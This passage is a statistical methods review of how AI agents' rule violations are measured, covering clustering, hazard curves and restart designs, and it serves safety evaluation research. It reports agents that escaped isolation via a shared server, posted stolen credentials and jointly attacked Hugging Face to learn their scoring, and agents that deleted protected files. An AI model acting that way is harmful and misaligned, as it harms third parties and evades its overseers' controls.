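In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) used it on 1,249 test items they built from 157 recorded agent runs. In each item, a run is stopped at a risky decision and a model has to give the next action. Many items are variations of the same run, for instance with more people affected or without a confirmation step. The most capable models acted unsafely on 5–7% of the items where they could fulfil the request safely, and on 27–40% of those where they could not.

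To estimate the uncertainty in such a gap, an analyst draws 157 source runs with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a run is drawn, all the items built from it go into a new dataset. The analyst calculates the gap in that dataset and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

Shang and colleagues drew 10,000 such samples, and the interval excluded zero for all 20 models they tested. It also excluded zero when they used only the 408 pairs of items that matched except for whether a safe way existed. Drawing the 1,249 items individually would have treated eight variations on one run as eight separate situations. Because their samples avoided this, the result is good evidence that the gap would hold for other source runs of the same kind. The agreement among the 20 models is weaker evidence than 20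 independent results would be, because all the models answered the same items.

The bootstrap can also narrow the interval for the difference between early and late hazards. If each task contributes equally to the early and late steps, a risky task raises both hazards, and much of its effect cancels out in the difference. Drawing whole tasks accounts for this cancellation because it keeps each task's early and late steps together. Multiplying the variance by the design effect of a single rate would ignore it and make the interval too wide.

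With few clusters, the method becomes unreliable. With five tasks, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 85% of the time, even if the task averages follow a normal distribution. With 20 tasks, it does so about 93% of the time. Rare violations make this worse. If all the violations in a log come from one of 20 tasks, that task is missing from 36% of the artificial datasets, and the upper limit of the interval is three times the observed rate. But finding one risky task in 20 is compatible with up to 25% of all tasks being risky, so the true rate could be five times the observed one. If no task has a violation, every artificial dataset has no violations either, and the interval has zero width.

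The analyst also has to decide what counts as a cluster. Shen and colleagues' cases fall into six areas, such as email and finance, and cases within an area may resemble each other. Resampling individual cases ignores this resemblance, but resampling whole areas would leave only six clusters. AISI's 122 runs all used the same cybersecurity challenge, so the analyst cannot estimate from them how much the violation rate varies between challenges.

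### Risky runs that imitate escalation

Correlation between the steps of a run can also shift an estimate, and more data does not correct this. Take again an equal mix of runs with constant hazards of 0.1% and 1% per step that continue after a violation. With 100,000 steps from each half, the expected counts are:

| Runs | Steps | Violations | Violations directly followed by another |
|---|---|---|---|
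| Safer half | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Riskier half | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| All | 200,000 | 1,100 | 10.1 |

The overall risk of a violation per step is 1,100 in 200,000, or 0.55%. On the step just after a violation, the risk is 10.1 in 1,100, or 0.92%. It is higher there, even though no agent's risk ever changes, because 91% of the violations come from the riskier runs, so a step that follows a violation probably belongs to one of them. The same mix of runs made the hazard of a first violation fall when runs ended at their first violation.

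If each run $i$ has a constant risk $p_i$, with mean $\bar{p}$, the risk just after a violation is

$$\bar{p} + \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{\bar{p}} = \bar{p} + \rho(1-\bar{p})$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between two steps of the same run. The correlation that widens the interval therefore also creates the false rise. Its size depends on how unequal the runs are. If one run in ten has a 5% hazard and the rest have 0.05%, the overall risk is about 0.5% and the risk after a violation 4.6%, more than eight times as high.

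Two patterns that seem to support a causal effect also appear in the half-and-half example. The risk rises further after two violations in a row, to 0.99%, because a run with two violations almost certainly belongs to the riskier half. The risk is also still 0.92% fifty steps after a violation, as it would be if the violation had changed the agent permanently.

The explanation matters when an operator decides what to do after a violation. Restarting the task with a clean history should bring the risk back down if breaking one rule makes the agent more likely to break another, but not if the task itself makes the run risky. Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these explanations, because a risky task should produce more violations in the other runs too. But they aren't enough if the risk depends on something particular to one run, such as an early choice of tools.

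### Failure prediction within and between tasks

In research on predicting agent failures, differences between tasks can account for much of an apparent pattern. Many such studies score a predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90.

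The 0.90 comes from 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful run. In 81 pairs, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful run from the easy one, so the ranking is right. In 18, both runs come from the same task and tie, and each tie counts as half. The remaining pair is ranked wrongly. The total is 81 + 9 = 90 out of 100. Within either task, all runs have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

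When there are many tasks, very few pairs of runs come from the same task. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' main datasets, less than 0.07% of pairs did, so replacing random guesses within tasks with perfect predictions would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004. A predictor that used only the failure rate of other runs by the same model on the same task reached an AUROC of 0.945 on 80,036 coding runs. These runs came from three language models, so part of the score could reflect differences between models. In a dataset with only one model, the predictor reached 0.974.

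That the score within tasks is 0.5 follows from how the predictor works and is not an experimental finding. The more informative results come from predictors that do read the run:

| Turns of the run that the predictor sees | AUROC, all runs pooled | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Part of the improvement in the table could come from selection, because fewer than half of the runs reached turn 20. In the single-model dataset, the score within tasks stayed at about 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled score was about 0.66. The early turns of a run therefore often show that the task is hard, but they seldom show whether this attempt will fail.

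These are task failures, and violations may depend less on the task. But an alarm that goes off after an agent's first violation could score well in pooled data for the same reason, so it would need the same test within tasks. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that violations can depend on the task about as strongly as failures do. In a dataset of 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that about 70% of the variance in failure was between combinations of model and task, close to the correlation of 0.7 calculated for GPT-5.5's violations.

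### Lee's off-path calls

Comparing steps within a single run removes stable differences between runs. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) does this to estimate the 22.7-point rise in deviation after a tool call that departs from the standard path. The data are from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee kept 515 model-task combinations with at least one success and one failure. A call departs from the path unless more than half of the successful runs on that task by models from other families used the same tool.

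The regression uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls:

$$y_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \beta\,y_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t+1}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is 1 if call $t$ of run $i$ is off the path and 0 otherwise. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.227, with a 95% interval of 0.202 to 0.252. The average rate of off-path calls is 18.1%.

Each run has its own intercept $\alpha_i$, which absorbs everything that stays constant during the run, including the task, the model, the prompt and a general tendency to leave the path. A mix of safer and riskier runs therefore cannot produce this result. If anything, the intercepts make the estimate too low, for the same reason that averages within runs understated streaks in basketball. With about 24 calls per run, the estimate could be five or six points too low.

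However, the paper describes no control for anything that changes during a run, such as the step number or the stage of the task. Suppose each run has 24 calls, and no call influences the next. Suppose also that 4% of the first 16 calls are off the path, compared with 47% of the last 8, perhaps because the agent checks its work in ways that vary between models. The overall rate would be 18%, and Lee's regression would still give a coefficient between 23 and 24 points, because most off-path calls occur in the last 8.

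Retries could have the same effect. Lee reports that agents call the same failed tool again in about 47% of cases. If that tool is off the path, the retry counts as another departure, although the agent may only be repeating one decision.

Lee's causal argument relies on random sampling. Two runs by one model on one task differ only because the model samples its answers at random, so neither the task nor the model can explain a difference in behaviour between them. This supports comparisons between successful and failed runs. It does not make each off-path call random within a run, because the call depends on everything before it, and those earlier events can also affect the next call.

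Another of Lee's tests treats a run's first off-path call as an event and compares runs before and after it. This requires runs that left the path early to have behaved until then like those that left it late, but they were already using a noticeably different set of tools. The estimated effect was not significant, and runs that left the path earlier were no less likely to succeed. Lee takes these results as evidence that runs fail through gradual, self-reinforcing drift rather than a single decisive mistake. But if each departure made the next more likely and so led to failure, runs that left the path earlier should have failed more often, and they did not.

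Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could make it both stay closer to the path and succeed, and proposes copying runs at the point where they drift, steering one copy back and leaving the other alone. Without such an experiment, the coefficient is good evidence that off-path calls cluster within a run, but weak evidence that one causes the next. It is even weaker evidence about violations, because the rules may allow an unusual tool.

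### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal server, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test would score them.

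Counting this as 700 independent violations would be badly misleading, because the agents' behavior had several shared causes. One was the server, and another was that mistakes in the test made many agents' tasks impossible. According to OpenAI, most of the attack came from one internal research model, which had been trained while an earlier message board existed.

The agents also influenced each other directly. On 10 July, one found 14 users' Hugging Face login credentials and posted them on the board. The next day, another agent obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and agents in separate evaluations repeated its method. In nine of the 30 randomly chosen runs that METR examined, the agent had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Such contact raises both the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds, because a password that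 works for one agent works for all of them.

Suppose there were 20,000 agents. The violation rate would then be 3.5%, and treating the agents as independent would give a 95% interval of 3.2% to 3.8%. This interval is far too narrow, because the number of agents that broke the rules depended on a few early events, such as the first messages on the board. If those events had gone differently, a repeat of the evaluation might have had no attack or a much larger one.

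Suppose each of 1,200 connected agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack on its own, and about 700 take part once any agent starts one. An attack then occurs in 11% of evaluations. On average, 6.6% of agents commit a violation, but in any single evaluation the share is either 0% or about 58%. The correlation between two agents' outcomes is 0.55, which gives a design effect of about 670, so the 1,200 agents provide less information than two independent agents would.

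Comparing the agents that used the board with those that did not could overstate the board's influence. About 58% of the agents that used it joined the attack, but METR reports that the agents that found the board usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat, so they might have broken more rules even without it. A fair estimate would require giving some agents access to a board at random and denying it to others with the same tasks.

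### Shared events in the hazard curve

When many runs start together, a single event can look like an effect of step number. Suppose every agent has a 0.1% hazard of breaking a rule at each step, but a posted password raises it to 2% for the next ten steps. If all runs start at the same time and the password appears when they are at step 60, the pooled hazard rises twentyfold at step 61 and falls back at step 71. An analyst might conclude that agents become more likely to break rules after 60 steps, when the increase came from all of them reading the same message.

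If ten groups of runs started at different times, so that the ten risky steps fall in a different part of the first 100 steps for each group, the pooled curve has no jump and the hazard is about 0.3% throughout. Plotting violations by date and time shows the event in both cases, so timestamps are worth keeping as well as step numbers.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident started at different times. METR describes further groups joining on 10 and 11 July, so the attack, which started on 11 July, began early in some runs and late in others. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs from two groups with different start times stopped simultaneously, for reasons METR could not establish. The attack wound down after this, but many of the participants were no longer running, so the decline does not show that the remaining agents had become more cautious.

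The risk really did increase for an agent that came across the board during its run and joined the attack. But the hazard curve is misleading about the cause, because the same agent might have completed all its steps without a violation if nobody had posted anything.

### The chance that any run violates

An operator with many agents may care most about whether at least one of them breaks a rule. If $N$ runs are independent and each has a probability $F$ of a violation, the probability of at least one violation is $1-(1-F)^N$. Bouke points out that agents can be dependent even without a channel between them, because they may share the same model, environment or task difficulty. Without independence, the probability of at least one violation can lie anywhere between $F$ and the smaller of 1 and $N \times F$.

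For 100 runs with a 1% chance each, these bounds are as wide as they could be:

| How violations are related | Chance of at least one | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All runs violate together or none do | 1% | 100 |
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| Never more than one run violates | 100% | 1 |

In every row, the expected number of violations is one. Shared causes usually move a group of agents towards the first row, where incidents are rarer but much larger. An operator who assumes independence would then expect frequent small incidents and underestimate the chance of a large one. The pattern in the last row is less common, but could occur if agents compete for something only one can take, such as a single-use password.

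The bounds hold only if $F$ describes the conditions in which the agents run. In the invented example, an agent on its own has a 0.01% chance of attacking, while an agent in contact with the others has a 6.6% chance on average. Tests of isolated agents would therefore understate the expected number of violations by a factor of more than 600. Bouke proposes testing for this effect by comparing two groups of equal size, one whose agents can share findings and one whose agents cannot, with the same total number of steps allowed for each group.

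## How the distortions combine, and which study designs remove them

A real log usually contains several distortions at once, and they can cancel out. Take again a large set of runs, half with a hazard of 0.1% per step and half with 1%, where every run ends at its first violation. This time the agents do escalate, and every run's hazard rises steadily by half over 100 steps:

| Step | Hazard in safer runs | Hazard in riskier runs | Riskier runs' share of the risk set | Pooled hazard |
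|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 1.00% | 50% | 0.55% |
| 50 | 0.12% | 1.25% | 38% | 0.55% |
| 100 | 0.15% | 1.50% | 25% | 0.48% |

The pooled hazard stays level for the first half and then falls, even though every run's hazard rises, because the riskier runs leave the risk set sooner. By step 100, their departure outweighs the rise within each run. Even if every run's hazard doubled, the pooled hazard at step 100 would be only 0.57%, which few studies could distinguish from 0.55%.

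Two distortions can also cancel and give the right answer by accident. If each run's hazard is constant, the pooled hazard falls to 0.36% by step 100. Suppose the judge raises no false alarms early in a run but wrongly flags 0.2% of clean steps at the end. The rate of flags is then 0.55% at the start and 0.56% at the end, which correctly suggests that no agent has changed. An analyst who corrects only the judge's errors will see the rate decline and may wrongly conclude that the agents have changed.

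Distortions that point the same way multiply. In the next example, runs continue after a violation and the risk of each call never changes:

| Change during the run | Risk per turn, early | Risk per turn, late | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer runs finish early | 0.55% | 1.00% | 1.8 times |
| Agents go from one call per turn to three | 0.55% | 1.63% | 3.0 times |
| Both | 0.55% | 2.97% | 5.4 times |

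### Bouke's audit and reporting standard

An analyst can separate combined distortions only if the log records how each run ended, which attempts the environment blocked, and what counts as a step. Bouke checked how often published material includes this information. He searched for incident reports and multi-step safety evaluations dated from January 2025 to 26 September 2026, and stopped when two rounds of searching in a row found nothing new. He then answered a fixed list of questions about each of the 102 evaluations and 22 incidents he found. For the evaluations, a script used the answers to determine which quantities an outsider could estimate.

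Of the 26 evaluations known to release step-level runs, six do so only in part. For another 43, Bouke could not determine whether such records are public, so 26 is a minimum. His verdicts on the 26 are:

| What an outsider could estimate, in some cases after relabelling the logs | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Hazard of a prohibited effect | 11 |
| Attempts and the share that succeed, separately | 9 |
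| Hazard of stopping safely | 3 |
| All of these, with running out of budget recorded separately from failure | 0 |

The conditions behind the zero in the last row are stricter than a study of escalation needs, because such a study can estimate the hazard of a violation without estimating the hazard of stopping safely. It could start from the 11 evaluations in the first row. Of these, Xu and Wu's experiment on reasoning effort comes closest to meeting every condition, but none of its 840 runs contained an unauthorised tool call, so it can give only an upper limit on the hazard of a violation.

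One auditor extracted all the answers. A second extractor, who did not see them, repeated the main questions for all the incidents and for 30 evaluations. The two gave the same answer for 86% of incidents on whether agents coordinated with each other, but for only 55% on whether the task was possible. They agreed on the step unit for half of the evaluations. A third pass rechecked 50 evaluations, including all 26 in the table, and changed 108 of the first auditor's 550 answers. The other 52 evaluations did not get this recheck, so the totals for all 102 are approximate. One of these totals is the 79 evaluations that do not separate running out of budget from failure. Bouke calculates that it would rise to 90 if every partial or unclear answer were counted as not separating the two.

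The incident reports contain even less of what a hazard estimate needs. They describe the attempt that succeeded but not how many attempts came before it or how many the environment blocked. Nine of the 22 reports do not record whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and five do not record whether it tried to stop.

Bouke's proposed standard asks evaluators to publish one row of data per attempt. The main fields are:

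| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Attempt number, in a unit fixed in advance | Forming the risk set at each step |
| Whether a prohibited attempt was blocked or took effect | Separating the agent's attempts from a weak boundary |
| Completion, safe stop, stop by a monitor, or end of budget | Separating competing events from censoring |
| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software let it | Finding agents that could not give up |
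| Whether the task was possible, the budget, and whether the agent knew the budget | Comparing runs under different conditions |
| The task, and any group of agents the run belonged to | Calculating intervals that allow for clustering |

He asks that incident reports state whether the task was possible within the rules, whether the agent had a way to stop and used it, and how the boundary failed. Reports should also give the number of agents, any channel the agents shared, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure.

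With the standard, an analyst could correct for censoring and weak boundaries, but it has no fields for the type of step, the opportunities to break a rule or the accuracy of the judge. It also has only one field for what follows the first prohibited effect, so an analyst could tell whether a blocked attempt leads to more attempts, but not whether a successful violation leads to more violations. Evaluators could fix this by continuing to publish one row per attempt after the first prohibited effect.

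### Designs that control the steps

Better records help an analyst correct a distortion afterwards, while a suitable design prevents it:

| Design | False pattern it prevents |
|---|---|
| One step unit, fixed in advance | A trend that depends on the analyst's choice of unit |
| A simulation that lets runs continue after a violation | A falling hazard because riskier runs leave first |
| A common length for all runs | A jump in the hazard when safer runs finish |
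| Random order of step types | A rise because risky kinds of step come late |
| Repeated runs of one task | Trends and repeat violations caused by a mix of tasks |
| Restarts from one saved state | Repeat violations caused by riskier runs instead of by the first violation |

None of these designs removes a judge's errors or makes rare violations common, so researchers still need steps labelled by people and large samples.

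Fixing the unit in advance prevents analysts from choosing whichever unit gives the most striking result. But the amount of activity in each unit can still change during a run, for example if the agent makes more calls per turn as it goes. Publishing the numbers of calls, turns and tokens together lets others check for this.

Letting runs continue after a violation keeps the riskier runs in the data. In the first example of this section, the rate of all violations would then show its true increase, from 0.55% to 0.83%. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tracks violations this way in a simulated folder where announcements change which files are locked during the episode. Agents that acted without reasoning beforehand broke the rule increasingly often as the episode went on, while agents that reasoned stayed at a low rate.

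Part of the rise may occur because the agent has more changed locks to track late in an episode. But Qwen3-8B without reasoning also broke the rule in 12.8% of its attempts on files whose lock had never changed, compared with at most 0.4% with reasoning. The overall pattern remained when every file at every turn was counted as an opportunity, although the agent's earlier commands partly determine those opportunities. A simulation can also leave out reactions that would follow a real violation, such as a colleague's complaint or a locked account. If an agent learns that nothing happens when it breaks a rule, it may become more likely to break another.

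If all runs have the same length, every run contributes data at every step. However, agents that finish early must be given more work, and a change in their risk may come from switching tasks. Agents at the same step may also have made different amounts of progress. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the number a run takes, which is often higher because of errors. At step 60, one agent may be on schedule in a long task while another is stuck in a task that should have taken 20 steps.

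When an agent works through separate items, researchers can shuffle them so that early and late steps contain the same mix on average. They can't do this for tasks with a natural order, such as writing a report and then publishing it. Even after shuffling, a trend may come from the particular items the agent has already handled rather than the number of steps.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly one earlier item can affect an agent. In the experiment, an agent received ten requests in a row, for example to delete old files, and had to keep any file under a legal hold. The seventh file was under a hold. In one version of the queue, the third file had been under a hold that was later lifted, so the agent could properly delete it. The other version differed only in that the third file was an ordinary one.

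All 13 models committed more violations at the seventh file after a lifted hold, though for two of them the difference could be due to chance. For Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the most affected model, the number of violations in 1,536 runs rose from 84 (5.5%) to 813 (53%). These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the paper's main results use the sampling setting with the largest effect for each model.

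Suppose researchers shuffled a queue containing one lifted hold and one active hold. The later the active hold came, the more likely the agent would already have handled the lifted one. Nemotron's violation rate would rise from about 5% with the active hold at position 1 to 53% with it at position 10. The rate would really rise with step number, but only a comparison of paired queues would show that a single earlier item caused the rise.

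Repeating one task removes differences between tasks, which can be large. Tian and colleagues also sent the same request ten times, each in a new session. After a lifted hold, the most affected model, presumably Nemotron again, released the restricted item at least once in about three quarters of the cases. If every case had carried a 53% risk per request, ten requests would have produced a release in more than 99.9% of cases, so some cases must be much safer than others. Repetition reveals such differences, but running one case many times doesn't show how risky the others are, and it doesn't remove differences that arise within a run.

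### Restarts from a saved state

To test whether one violation leads to another, researchers can save the agent's context and environment just before a decision and start many copies from that point, half of them with a violation in their history. Since the copies are otherwise identical, any systematic difference in their next actions comes from the violation.

This takes far less data than waiting for repeat violations in ordinary runs. If a violation raises the risk at the next step from 0.1% to 1%, about 1,000 restarts of each version would probably be enough to detect the increase, while ordinary runs would need some 300,000 steps. The restarts should still come from many saved states.

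Researchers have already built the necessary software to study other questions. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which studies when agents should act rather than ask, copies the environment at each decision, tries every permitted type of action for one turn, and then lets the same agent continue. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) resumed eight agents from saved points in 192 tasks, once with a neutral reminder and once with a safety warning. They did this with and without an earlier jailbreak (a prompt meant to override a model's safety training) and analysed 12,148 pairs of continuations.

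Both studies could copy the whole environment. Restoring only the agent's context would leave the effects of its earlier actions in place, and a restored agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect, such as payments.

An analyst who has only finished logs can remove some of the distortion by carefully choosing which runs to compare. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines whether agents break a rule more often after a summary of their history omits that rule. It compares only runs with no violation before the first summary, so the consequences of an earlier violation aren't counted as an effect of the summary. But runs whose summaries omitted the rule may still differ in other ways from runs whose summaries kept it.

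### Errors placed in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) altered histories to study ordinary errors. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, only 14% of runs would have contained a mistake by then.

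To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the addition at that turn, so a wrong earlier total did not automatically make the new answer wrong.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors. Sinha and colleagues attribute this drop to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. The experiment therefore separates the effect of step number from that of earlier mistakes, and model size affected the two differently. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

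Errors in the history did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Many current agents also reason before they act, so earlier errors may affect them less.

The evidence from realistic tasks is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled this effect. They caution that judging whether a single step is correct is subjective in such tasks. They also sampled only failed runs, so their results don't measure how often agents make an error and recover.

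### Violations placed in the history

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) placed harmful actions in the history instead of arithmetic errors. Each of its 100 short scenarios describes three harmful actions that have already happened, such as paying for a leaked exam, and offers two safe and two unsafe next steps. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe step. This puts the upper limit on each model's rate of unsafe choices at about 3%, so any effect of the history on these models was small.

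Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe step in 76% of the scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. These rates may not be due to the history, because the study never paired the neutral prompt with a harmless history for comparison. Gemini's rate also fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order.

Rodríguez Salgado varied the number of earlier harmful actions only under a different prompt, which pressed the model to act consistently with its past. Under that prompt, GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe step in at most 3% of scenarios after zero or one harmful action, but in 76% after two. Gemini's rate rose from 4% after no harmful actions to 100% after one. This is good evidence that earlier harmful actions matter when a model is instructed to be consistent, but weak evidence about agents without such an instruction. The models also made only one decision per scenario, with reasoning switched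 off where possible.

Tian and colleagues edited the agents' own histories. In runs where an agent had correctly deleted the file whose hold had been lifted, they changed that one action to a skip and had the agent decide again about the restricted file. The agents then skipped the restricted file more often. The same change at an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect.

In this experiment, a permitted action raised the risk of a violation, which makes repeat violations harder to study. Suppose researchers insert the deletion of a protected file into an agent's history and find that the agent becomes more likely to delete the next one. The agent may have become more prone to breaking rules, or it may be repeating its last decision about a similar file. To tell these apart, researchers need a third history, in which the agent deletes a similar file with permission. Only the increase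 in risk over that history is an effect of having broken a rule.

Tian and colleagues' other results suggest that the agents misjudged the restricted file rather than knowingly breaking the rule. Most of the models they asked to judge the deletion beforehand classified it as allowed. Writing each file's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect.

### Inserted and chosen violations

An inserted violation may affect an agent differently from one it chose. Agents often reason before they act, so a chosen violation can leave a justification in the context, such as the flight-booking agent's remark that it was making an exception. An inserted violation has no justification unless the researchers write one, which may be more or less persuasive than the agent's own. The agent may also notice that the inserted text is not in its own style.

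The rest of the history may not fit the insertion either. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which edits a model's earlier replies in recorded conversations, points out that the user's later messages stay the same, though a real user might have responded differently. In an agent's log, a file the agent supposedly deleted at step 10 might still appear in a folder listing at step 12. Researchers can avoid this by inserting the violation immediately before the restart and carrying it out in the copied environment.

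Agents also tend to break rules in particular situations, such as after several permitted approaches have failed. Inserting violations into randomly chosen histories measures the average effect over all situations, which may be larger or smaller than the effect in situations where agents break rules on their own.

Researchers can also sample the agent's next turn many times from a saved state, without inserting anything. If the agent breaks a rule in 10% of samples from that state, 1,000 samples give about 100 violations and 900 other turns, all with the agent's own reasoning. The researchers then let every copy continue in its own environment. Only random sampling determined which copies broke the rule, so if the two groups later differ by more than chance can explain, that turn caused the difference.

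That effect includes whatever the violation achieved. A stolen password can make further violations easier, and a forged approval can make them unnecessary by completing the task. The method works best in states where violations are fairly common. At a risk of 0.1%, obtaining 100 violations would take 100,000 samples. States with a risk of 10% need far fewer samples but may not be typical of the agent's work.
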